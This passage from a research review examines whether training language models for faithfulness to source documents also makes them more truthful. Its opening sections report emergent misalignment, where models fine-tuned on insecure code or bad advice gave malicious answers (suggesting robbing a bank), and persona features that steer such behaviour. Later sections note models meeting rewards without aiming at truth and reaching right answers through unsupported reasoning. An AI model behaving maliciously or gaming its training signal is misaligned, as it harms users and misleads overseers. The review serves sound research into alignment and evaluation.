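The third premise requires narrow training to have a broad effect, but narrow training has had more surprising effects than this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while a model trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

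Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the model also scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Training on code had made the model less truthful about other things, which is roughly the reverse of the third premise.

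*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same domains did not produce the effect. The paper also produced it through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This setup is closer to faithfulness training, and it shows that a single score per answer can be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly.

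Wang and colleagues then looked for features, recurring patterns of internal activity, that had grown stronger during the harmful training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

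They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits. By the same reasoning, training on faithful summaries might make a model more likely to imitate a scrupulous character, who is also careful when answering from memory. This is probably the best argument for the third premise.

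Later work suggests the spread has limits. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. A model could likewise learn to write faithful summaries long before its other behaviour changed.

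Distance from the training data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Trained models tended to give less malicious answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half.

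They take these results as evidence against the persona explanation, because the behaviour of a model instructed to act evil does not depend on distance in this way. If they are right, the third premise is less likely to hold. Most summarisation prompts contain a long document and closed-book questions contain none, so the two kinds of prompt are probably far apart.

### Why a harmful spread does not establish a beneficial one

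Even if bad behaviour learned in one task spread to every other task, that would not show that good behaviour spreads in the same way. One reason is that training can accidentally make a model less capable, and so produce more wrong answers, but no similar accident would produce more right ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual measure of emergent misalignment does not distinguish it from a general loss of capability.

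The persona explanation itself predicts a difference between training on insecure code and training on faithful summaries. Someone who slips a security flaw into another person's program without mentioning it is probably malicious, so the code examples point to a particular kind of character. A faithful summary of the Ostley item could come from a careful scholar or from a press officer who repeats whatever the town hall puts out, so the summary examples do little to favour the scholar.

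Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether spread is symmetric, meaning that the effect of training trait A on trait B predicts the effect of training B on A. They trained models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended effect. The correlation between effects in the two directions was only 0.18 in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples, but 0.56 in reinforcement learning. Training some benign traits also had unwelcome side effects. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

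There is some evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the subject of the training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. But this training mostly restored earlier behaviour, which is a smaller achievement than improving a normal model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in a smaller model trained on financial advice. The good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones, and the fast recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. Faithfulness training also changes the length of answers, so tests of its wider effects need to control for length too.

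The strongest result comes from another OpenAI study. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks, and significantly worse on one. The average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points.

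So beneficial training in one domain can improve behaviour in others. But the reward in that training directly targeted the traits that spread, including truthfulness, which in a health conversation could mean correcting an unsupported medical claim. A consistency checker would instead give a summary a lower score for correcting its source.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) adds that supervised training generalises better when it includes the reason for a behaviour. A checker's score doesn't include a reason, and the model could raise the score in several ways that have little to do with truth.

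### Four accounts of what the model learns

The simplest possibility is that the model learns to say less and copy more, since both satisfy a checker. In Roit and colleagues' study, the summaries became shorter and vaguer, and the share of their words that also appeared in the article rose from 69 to 75 per cent.

A second account is that the model learns to favor the source text in the prompt over its memory when the two conflict. It may still write full, detailed answers, and its memory is no more or less accurate than before.

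The model might instead learn to withhold any statement that lacks support. With no document available, it might then answer only when it has a firm memory of the fact.

Finally, the model might learn to aim for truth. It would rely on the document because documents are usually right, and leave out claims the document doesn't support because they are often wrong.

Suppose that before training, a model summarises the Ostley item as "Mayor Ruth Adeyemi, a former teacher, reopened the town's library on Monday." The item contains nothing about teaching. After training, the model leaves out "a former teacher". It might do so to keep the summary short, because the phrase isn't in the item, because nothing supports it, or because it is probably false. The model can earn the same reward whichever of these four reasons it acts on.

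The summary is the same in each case, so the classifier gives it the same score. If the model is also equally likely to write it in each case, the penalty for drift is the same too, and training does not favor one account over another.

The accounts can predict different summaries during training when the article omits or misstates a fact that the model has learned. A model that has learned to write what is true might include a correct job title that the article omits, or change the article's date for *Frankenstein* to 1818, and either choice should lower its reward. It can avoid this by treating the summary as a report of what the article says, but it then earns no more reward than a model that matches the article without regard to truth.

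### What each account predicts

Researchers cannot tell the accounts apart by the reward, so they have to test the trained model on other tasks. The table below is this reference's own analysis. In the last column, the model is given the Ostley item, a false source, with the question "When was *Frankenstein* first published?" The question asks about the novel, not the item, and the model can give the correct date from memory. An asterisk marks a prediction that differs from those of at least two other accounts.

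| What the model learned | New task with a source | Closed-book question it can answer | Closed-book question it cannot answer | False source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To say less and copy more | Fewer unsupported statements, in shorter answers with more copying* | Same answer, in fewer words | Still guesses, in fewer words | Repeats 1820 |
| To trust the source over memory | Fewer unsupported statements | No change | Still guesses | Repeats 1820 |
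| To withhold unsupported statements | Fewer unsupported statements | Declines more often* | Declines more often* | Repeats 1820 |
| To aim at truth | Fewer false statements, but true additions remain* | Gives the right answer more often* | Declines more often* | Answers 1818* |

If a model made fewer unsupported statements on a new task with a source, that would confirm the second premise but do little to distinguish between the accounts. Researchers would also have to record how long the answers are, how much they copy from the source, and whether the remaining unsupported statements are true.

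The closed-book questions are more useful, as long as researchers first sort them into those the model can answer and those it can't. If the model declines more often on both kinds, it has become more cautious and may be withholding answers it knows. If it declines more often only on questions it can't answer, it is distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. That could mean it aims at truth, or that it has learned when to withhold an answer. If neither rate changes, that would suggest the training taught the model to trust the source, or to be brief if its answers are shorter.

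For longer answers from memory, such as a short biography, researchers need to measure both the share of statements that are false and the number that are true. This is because a model that has only learned to say less will also make fewer false statements.

The false source gives the clearest evidence of an aim at truth, since the other accounts all predict 1820. The withholding account's prediction is the least certain, because the source supports 1820 but the model's memory supports 1818, and a model that checks only whether a statement has support could accept either.

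None of these tests establishes the fourth premise. The right answer to a neutral question is also the honest one, so a model can give it without any commitment to honesty. To test for that commitment, researchers have to give the model a reason to say something it doesn't believe.

A model may also learn a mixture, such as a lot of brevity and a little caution. Comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same training could help show what the model learned. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that a trained trait often spreads in proportion to how strongly the model learned it in the original domain. If faithfulness spreads the same way, the versions that improve most on summaries should also change most on other tasks.

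All of these comparisons need a control model that had the same amount of training on ordinary summaries, without the faithfulness reward. Hunter and colleagues found that training changed their models in characteristic ways whichever trait it targeted, an effect they call drift. Without a control, researchers could mistake drift for an effect of the faithfulness reward.

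## Transfer to other tasks that supply a source

The tasks closest to summarisation also give the model a document but ask it to do something else with it. If faithfulness training has no effect on these tasks, it is unlikely to affect answers to questions asked without a document. Roit and colleagues' summariser kept part of its improvement when it was applied to news instead of Reddit posts, but it was still writing summaries. Other researchers have tested transfer between tasks that are much less similar.

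### From lists of names to clinical reports

In 2023, Jones and colleagues ran an experiment with a deliberately artificial training task. The prompt contains a list of random names and a request, such as to give the first five people whose first name starts with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination, here meaning an unsupported statement. A program can detect these by checking the list, so the training signal has none of the blind spots of an entailment classifier.

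The task also had to be one on which models invent things. The researchers first tried asking for the words of a sentence in reverse order, or for two sentences with their words interleaved. The models did badly at both, but they didn't make things up. When asked to interleave two sentences, for example, they often wrote one after the other. The lists of names worked better. Vicuna and Orca, two open models with 13 billion parameters each, gave exactly the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and more than 83 per cent of their answers contained a name that wasn't on the list.

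Jones and colleagues trained the models on 100,000 of these examples, either by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights or by prefix-tuning, their preferred method, which adds to the system message. A model converts each word or fragment of its input into a long row of numbers before processing it. The researchers appended extra rows, which correspond to no words, to the system message and adjusted them until the model got the names right. They could then put the same rows in front of any other request.

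Training on such a narrow task could easily disturb the model's other behaviour. To limit this, the researchers mixed in 50,000 reference prompts, which asked questions about short passages, and penalised the model for answering them differently from how it had before this training. These prompts don't teach the model anything new.

They then tested the models on three realistic tasks: answering 1,000 Bing queries, each from ten retrieved passages; summarising parts of meetings from transcripts (852 questions); and writing clinical reports from 207 conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 listed the unsupported passages in each output and scored it out of 10. Any score below 10 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a hallucination. All the trained versions in it used reference data.

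| Model | Part trained | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | System message | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca | All weights | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna | None | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | System message | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna | All weights | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

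With the system message learned from practice at copying names, Orca's average fell from 25.8 to 18.3 per cent, but more than four fifths of that improvement came from the clinical reports. The changes on the other two tasks were about 2 points each, only slightly larger than their margins of error. Vicuna's average fell by 2.5 points, and its rate on meeting summaries rose slightly. The evidence for transfer through the system message therefore comes mainly from Orca's results on the clinical reports.

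Training all of Orca's weights made its results on the realistic tasks worse, although this method did better than the system message on the names task. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model learned accidental features of the names task, such as its use of line breaks, as they had worried it might. After training on names alone, the models wrote fewer line breaks on the realistic tasks, and adding the reference data largely restored them. A model that avoids line breaks may write "The items are:" and then stop without listing any.

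This explanation fits Vicuna's results better than Orca's. When the researchers trained all of Vicuna's weights on names alone, its average hallucination rate rose to 58.2 per cent, and adding the reference data brought it down to 33.7 per cent. Orca's rate was about 31 per cent with or without the reference data. If accidental features caused Orca's extra hallucinations, the reference data probably did not correct them.

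### Did the models just leave things out?

Roit and colleagues' summariser had improved largely by leaving out details, which could also explain a lower hallucination rate here. Jones and colleagues tested this on the clinical reports by counting supported medical terms, which also appeared in the conversation, and unsupported ones, which did not. With the learned system message, Orca's reports lost 19 per cent of their unsupported terms but only 1.4 per cent of their supported ones. Vicuna's lost 32 per cent of their unsupported terms and 15 per cent of their supported ones. Both models therefore became more selective, but Vicuna also left out more of what the conversation supported.

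Full fine-tuning with reference data reduced the number of unsupported terms in Orca's reports by 37 per cent and the number of supported terms by 12 per cent, but GPT-4 still found a hallucination in 47.0 per cent of the reports, the same as before. GPT-4's verdict treats a report with one invented detail the same as a report with ten, so full fine-tuning may have helped with the clinical reports in a way that the percentages in the table don't show. The term count is also flawed, because the software that finds medical terms detects a "rib" in the word "prescribe".

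Training without reference data was much more destructive. After full fine-tuning on names alone, the average number of supported terms in Vicuna's reports fell from 17.6 to 0.2, which is hardly enough for a useful clinical report.

### Rewards for short and long answers

Vicuna and Orca are obsolete, and a list of names is a very thin kind of document. A more recent method, CANOE, trains on questions about passages and uses reinforcement learning. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, started from simple facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as the fact that Super Mario's country of origin is Japan. GPT-4o turned these facts into 10,000 passages with questions, and the database supplied the answers:

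- 2,000 passages state the answer plainly.
- 2,000 require the model to link up to four facts.
- 1,000 combine several passages in random order, most of them irrelevant.
- 5,000 are counterfactual versions of these types, in which a similar but wrong answer replaces the right one.

In a counterfactual example, the passage might say that Super Mario comes from South Korea, and the model would have to answer "South Korea". This is meant to stop the model from earning rewards by answering from memory.

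For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn three rewards of one point each:

1. The accuracy reward depends on the short answer, which must match the expected answer exactly.
2. The proxy reward depends on the long answer. The program removes the passage, puts the long answer in its place and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns the point if the model can get the expected short answer from it.
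3. The format reward requires the three parts to appear with the right labels.

The model writes several responses to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A penalty again limits drift from the starting model.

The proxy reward resembles the QAGS checker, which also checks whether a text leads to the same answer as its source. Si and colleagues added it because a model rewarded only for short answers learned to copy fragments of the passage, even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's rating of that model's longer texts fell to 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the proxy reward.

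None of the three rewards penalises an unsupported detail. The long answer could state that Super Mario originated in Japan, add an invented story about his designer, and still earn every point. A drop in unsupported details on other tasks would therefore be a side effect of the training, which makes CANOE a more demanding test of transfer than a reward that targets such details directly.

### Eleven tests at different distances from the training data

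Si and colleagues evaluated the trained models on 11 tasks. The average score of LLaMA-3-Instruct-8B rose by 22.6 points, partly because it learned to give brief answers. On FiQA, a set of questions about true passages, its short answers matched the expected wording 11.4 per cent of the time before training and 82.7 per cent afterwards. The gain is much smaller, from 59.3 to 84.9 per cent, if an answer counts as correct whenever it contains the expected words.

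The next table uses this more lenient measure for questions with short answers. For the last three tasks, it uses the share of outputs in which MiniCheck, an automatic checker not used in CANOE's training, found no unsupported statement. The table shows changes from the untrained model, in percentage points, for LLaMA and Qwen-2.5-Instruct-7B.

The table also covers two comparison methods. "Imitation" is ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples. SCOPE, by Song Duong and colleagues, generates its own preference data for a single task. Si and colleagues used it to train models on XSum summaries.

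| Test | CANOE, LLaMA | CANOE, Qwen | Imitation, LLaMA | Imitation, Qwen | SCOPE, LLaMA | SCOPE, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false passages) | +22.6 | +14.2 | +12.1 | +8.8 | +6.4 | −13.1 |
| FiQA (true passages) | +25.6 | +15.0 | +0.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | −7.5 |
| CNQ (false passages) | +28.2 | +8.2 | +20.5 | −2.9 | +15.4 | −12.9 |
| FaithEval (false passages, multiple choice) | +22.6 | +14.4 | −9.0 | −5.8 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
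| FollowRAG (four sets of questions with search results) | +6.9 | +4.9 | −23.8 | −3.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| XSum (summaries) | +10.2 | +9.0 | −2.0 | −8.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| WikiLarge (simplified text) | +7.3 | +28.3 | −2.9 | −6.5 | +3.2 | +14.2 |
| CLAPNQ (answers of two or three sentences) | +6.4 | +4.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

The tests in the top four rows are close to CANOE's training data. Si and colleagues took their 41 types of fact, and their way of choosing popular Wikipedia topics, from ConFiQA and FiQA. CNQ and FaithEval use other questions, but their passages contain planted falsehoods, as did half of the training examples. High scores on these tests mostly show that the model learned what it was trained to do.

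The remaining rows are better evidence of transfer, because FollowRAG uses real questions and search results that may not include the answer, and the last three tasks require the model to compose text. LLaMA gained 6 to 10 points on these tasks, less than half of the 23 to 28 points it gained on the tests that resemble the training data. Qwen shows a similar difference, except on simplified text, where it gained 28 points after starting almost 20 points below LLaMA.

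Si and colleagues emphasise that the trained LLaMA beats GPT-4o on average, but it doesn't beat GPT-4o on any of the more distant tasks. On XSum, for example, 80.7 per cent of GPT-4o's summaries passed MiniCheck, against 74.4 per cent of LLaMA's. LLaMA's higher average comes from the tests close to its training data. On most of these, a model loses marks for giving the true answer when the passage is false.

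The models do not seem to have improved on the writing tasks just by writing less. GPT-4o rated the quality of LLaMA's XSum summaries at 85.8 after training, up from 70.9, and Qwen's also improved. In one example, the untrained Qwen was asked what Greeks say when they break plates and replied that the passages did not mention it. The trained version found a scene from a television comedy in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be the usual expression. Training made the model more willing to answer in this case, which would be unexpected if it had learned only to withhold doubtful statements.

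Si and colleagues also tested which parts of the training data mattered for the writing tasks. With all the data, LLaMA's average MiniCheck score on these tasks rose from 66.6 to 74.6. When they replaced the counterfactual passages with true ones, the score reached only 69.7. Replacing the 1,000 mixed-passage examples, a tenth of the data, with plain ones also lowered the gain, to a score of 70.2. Harder and more varied examples seem to transfer better, whether or not their content is true.

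### The same examples with a different method

Training both models to imitate the same examples raised their scores on ConFiQA but lowered them on all the more distant tasks. LLaMA's accuracy with real search results fell from 44.8 to 21.0 per cent. These examples had produced transfer when used with CANOE's rewards. Imitating them instead harmed performance outside the training task, much as full fine-tuning on names had done with Orca.

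In the successful versions, part of the training preserved the model's ordinary way of writing. CANOE did this with the proxy reward and the penalty for drift, and Vicuna's training did it with the reference data. Without such a safeguard, a model trained to give very short answers may carry that format into tasks where it doesn't belong. Changes to the weights alone don't explain the failures, because CANOE changes them too.

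### From summaries to other tasks

Experiments with names and short questions can show that faithfulness sometimes transfers, but the argument for transfer is about training on summaries. SCOPE's results in the table come closest to testing the effect of that training. After training on XSum, both models wrote more faithful simplified texts. They gained only 1 to 2 points on CLAPNQ, which could easily be due to chance with 600 questions.

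On the questions with short answers, the two models' results changed in opposite directions. After SCOPE training, LLaMA's answers contained the expected words more often but were less often an exact match (35.7 per cent on ConFiQA, down from 49.2). LLaMA may have been writing longer answers, which are more likely to contain the expected words.

Qwen did worse on both measures in ConFiQA, FiQA and CNQ, probably because it had become worse at finding the answer in a passage. Where the passages were false, a lower score could also mean that it had begun to answer correctly from memory, but its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points on FiQA, where the passages are true.

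SCOPE, which trains on summaries, also improved summaries less than CANOE did. It raised LLaMA's score on XSum by 6.1 points, while CANOE raised it by 10.2 without training on any summaries. Summarisation may therefore be a poor starting point for developers who want a model to be faithful to documents generally, because it gives the model little practice in finding a particular fact or ignoring irrelevant text. These results cover only one method of summary training on two small models, so other methods might transfer better.

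### Correct answers and unsupported reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an answer can be right even if the reasoning is not supported by the source. CANOE's rewards ignore the reasoning altogether. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, examined it one step at a time. They call a step faithful if the supplied text supports every claim in it, or if the claim follows logically from that text. (Other researchers use "faithful reasoning" to mean that the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer, which is a separate matter.)

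Pham and colleagues had human annotators label 2,044 steps in 437 responses to questions that came with passages. Among the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still ended in the right answer. The researchers had chosen responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so this is not the rate in ordinary use, but it shows that a correct answer can be weak evidence that the steps leading to it were faithful.

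One question asked for the main international airport in the home city of a footballer's team. The model reasoned that the club was based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and gave the right airport. The passages did not say where Bromma is, so the annotators marked the step as unfaithful. As with the Irish Ambassador in Roit and colleagues' study, the added fact was true.

Pham and colleagues then trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning. One version of the reward depended only on the final answer, and the other added the share of reasoning steps that a separate model judged faithful. The table's answer score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on questions that require facts from several passages. The faithfulness columns give the share of steps that two larger models judged supported.

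| Size | Reward | Answer score | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | No training | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Answer only | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7 billion | Answer and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | No training | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4 billion | Answer only | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 billion | Answer and steps | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
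| 8 billion | No training | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | Answer only | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8 billion | Answer and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

When training rewarded only the answer, the smallest model's answer score more than doubled, but both judges found that its reasoning became less faithful. The decline was smaller in the largest model and absent in the middle one, so rewarding right answers does not always make reasoning less faithful. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found a larger effect in the same smallest model, where rewards for correct answers cut the share of answers supported by the source from 90 to 82 per cent.

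Adding a reward for faithful steps reversed the decline without reducing accuracy. The evidence for better reasoning is somewhat circular, because the two judges come from the same model families that labelled the training data for the step reward. The answer scores avoid this problem because they are based on comparison with known answers, and they improved at every size.

Pham and colleagues trained and tested on the same four collections of questions, so this experiment does not test transfer between tasks. It does show that an improvement can fail to spread even within a single response, because a model can learn to get the right answer from a document without learning to base its reasoning on that document. Ye and colleagues had suspected something similar when their reasoning model gained little from a reward that covered only its final summaries.

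### How far the second premise holds

The second premise holds in a limited form. Training a model to be faithful on one task can make it more faithful on another that supplies a source, and the best results don't come from just leaving things out. But the effect shrinks as the tasks become less alike, and the wrong training method can make the model less faithful. The gains seem to depend on varied training examples, some safeguard for the model's ordinary writing, and rewards that cover every part of the output meant to improve. The evidence is weaker for training on summaries, which gave consistent gains when models simplified text but not when they answered questions.

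These results are also weak evidence about truth, because GPT-4, MiniCheck and the judges of reasoning steps all compare the output only with the supplied text. CANOE's training rewarded thousands of false answers because a passage contained them, and LLaMA and Qwen still became more faithful on summaries and search results. Learning to rely on the text in the prompt is enough to explain that improvement.

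## Transfer to questions asked without a source

The third premise is that faithfulness training also makes a model more truthful when the prompt contains no document. A direct test would train a general-purpose model to write faithful summaries and compare its closed-book answers before and after training. Such tests seem to be rare. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues included one in their summarisation studies, and Si and colleagues' tables for their two models trained on XSum cover only tasks with a source.

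The closest substitutes for a direct test are experiments in which researchers train a model on questions about supplied passages and then ask it questions without passages. Two groups did this to check for harm, because a model trained to rely on documents might become worse at answering from memory. Their results could also show an improvement, but a test sensitive enough to rule out serious harm can easily miss a modest gain.

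### Training a model to prefer a false passage

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained four open models to follow a passage even when it contradicts what they remember. They built their training data, called ConFiQA, as follows:

1. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, such as that the footballer Bobby Moore was a British citizen and that Britain's head of state is Charles III.
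2. GPT-4 wrote a passage containing these facts.
3. A program replaced the key names. Moore became an American, and the president of the United States became Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.
4. GPT-4 wrote a question that depends on the facts, here about the head of state of Moore's country.
5. Templates produced two answers with short chains of reasoning. The preferred answer follows the altered passage and ends with Komšić, while the rejected answer follows the real facts and ends with Charles III.

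The training therefore favours a false answer over a true one. For each pair, DPO minimises this quantity, which shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (P_new(preferred) / P_start(preferred)) − log (P_new(rejected) / P_start(rejected))])

P_start and P_new are probabilities under the starting model and the model in training, as in Roit and colleagues' reward formula. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. All the probabilities are for a prompt that contains the altered passage. The loss does not measure how the model answers the same question without the passage, so any change in those answers is a side effect.

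The next table shows how often (in per cent) each model gave the passage's answer and how often it gave the true one, on questions that depend on a single fact.

| Model | Passage's answer, before | Passage's answer, after | Real answer, before | Real answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 44.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 11.0 |
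| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 43.3 | 11.6 |

Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, had almost no effect, raising Llama2's score from 61.5 to 63.2 per cent and Qwen2's from 24.0 to 24.8 per cent. The contrast between the preferred answers and the true ones apparently trained the models to rely less on memorized information.

This habit did not carry over well even to other tasks with a source. When Si and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, both models followed ConFiQA's false passages more often. But on FaithEval, which pairs false passages with multiple-choice questions, Llama's score fell from 52.0 to 37.5 per cent and Qwen's from 56.1 to 45.7. Both also did slightly worse on questions with real search results. Since the change did not carry over to a different question format, it is unlikely to improve answers when there is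 no passage.

### What TruthfulQA measures

To check whether the training had harmed answers from memory, Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass through your digestive system, but a model might answer that watermelons grow in your stomach. Models learn from human writing, so they may repeat the misconceptions in it.

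In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write an answer. A program calculates the probability that the model assigns to each listed option and usually derives three scores:

- MC1 is the share of questions where the best true option gets a higher probability than any false one.
- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true options.
- MC3 is the share of true options that get a higher probability than every false option.

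Faithfulness training targets details that a summary adds to its source, such as calling Kevin O'Malley an ambassador when the source doesn't. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as a myth about watermelon seeds. Training could reduce the first kind of error without affecting the second, leaving TruthfulQA scores unchanged.

The benchmark's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models have probably seen some of them in training, and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules, applied to the options without access to the question, could pick the right one almost 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark's creators released a version with two options per question in the same year, but Bi and colleagues had already run their tests.

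Finally, the multiple-choice scores cannot show whether a model would have declined to answer. Lin and colleagues' original version asks for written answers and counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so it needs a separate score for how informative the answers are. The multiple-choice version doesn't need that score because models can't decline to answer.

### TruthfulQA before and after

These are Bi and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores before and after training, in per cent.

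| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 32.9 → 31.7 | 50.3 → 48.1 | 24.0 → 23.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.8 → 41.4 | 59.4 → 59.8 | 31.8 → 30.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.7 → 52.7 | 69.9 → 68.1 | 39.5 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.8 → 43.0 | 61.1 → 61.8 | 32.7 → 32.5 |

Bi and colleagues conclude that the training did no harm, because the scores moved by no more than 1 per cent on average. That is true of each score averaged over the four models, but Llama2 and Mistral lost about 1.3 and 1.5 points on average across the three scores. The training also produced no clear gain. On MC1, Llama3 answered five more of the 817 questions correctly and Qwen2 one more, while MC3 fell slightly for all four models. Without margins of error, most of these changes are hard to distinguish from chance.

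The models became far more faithful to the passages in their prompts without becoming measurably more truthful about common misconceptions. We would expect this if they had learned to rely on the source over their memory, which makes no difference when there is no source. The scores would also stay about the same if the models had learned to say less and copy more, because they write nothing in this test. The test could not have shown whether they had learned to withhold unsupported statements.

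No model scored noticeably higher, which would be expected only of a model that had learned to aim at truth. But this training was very unlikely to produce such a model, because it rewarded false answers and penalised true ones. The experiment shows that greater faithfulness is not enough to make a model more truthful, but it leaves open what would happen after training on accurate documents, where faithful answers are usually true.

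Training that favoured false answers over true ones did little harm to truthfulness here, although training on insecure code had made GPT-4o much less truthful on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the passage accounts for each false answer, so a model can learn to answer from the passage without learning to say false things. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4o, and small models seldom show broad effects from narrow training.

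The training made models less likely to give particular facts, such as that Charles III is Britain's head of state. TruthfulQA could still have missed any resulting damage because its questions cover other subjects. Asking the ConFiQA questions again without their passages would show whether the models still gave the real answers.

### CANOE without its passages

Si and colleagues ran a similar check on CANOE, their method of reinforcement learning on questions about passages. They removed the false passages from FaithEval, which draws on school science questions, and counted the true option as correct. They report that CANOE "maintains the factuality" of the original models, but show the trained models' scores only in a chart. The text gives GPT-4o's scores as 96.3 per cent without the passages and 47.5 per cent with them.

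CANOE is a slightly better test of the third premise than Context-DPO, because half of its training passages were true. But Si and colleagues present the result as evidence that the models kept their accuracy, not that they improved. The questions are also easy for a strong model, as GPT-4o's score shows, so they leave such a model little room to improve. And because the test is multiple-choice, it is no better than TruthfulQA at detecting whether a model has become more willing to say "I don't know".

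Another of their results might hint at such a change. For each model, they collected the 110 unfaithful answers to which it had assigned the lowest probabilities. The CANOE models had been less confident in these answers than the other models were in theirs. A model that is less sure of its mistakes could more easily learn to withhold them. But all these answers came from tasks with a source, and a model's least confident mistakes may not be typical of the rest.

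In a more recent study, part of the reward explicitly disregarded whether an answer seemed true. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions. One part of the reward was for matching the known answer. The other part depended on how the model itself answered the question "Is the answer supported by the context, regardless of whether it seems factually correct?"

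The test was again FaithEval with its false passages. The model gave the passage's answer 28.2 per cent of the time before training, 61.8 per cent after training on known answers alone, and 70.4 per cent after training with both rewards. The additional reward therefore improved faithfulness on an unfamiliar task by about 9 points. A higher score on this test means that the model repeated something false more often, so the gain is not evidence of greater truthfulness.

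### Right, wrong or declined

Training for faithfulness doesn't teach a model facts it lacks, so it can increase correct answers to closed-book questions only when the model already knows the fact but fails to state it. Kim and colleagues found such errors, which rewording the question corrects. When the model doesn't know the answer, the best it can do is decline to answer. Truthfulness might therefore improve mostly because the model says "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly, a change that the TruthfulQA and FaithEval scores above cannot show.

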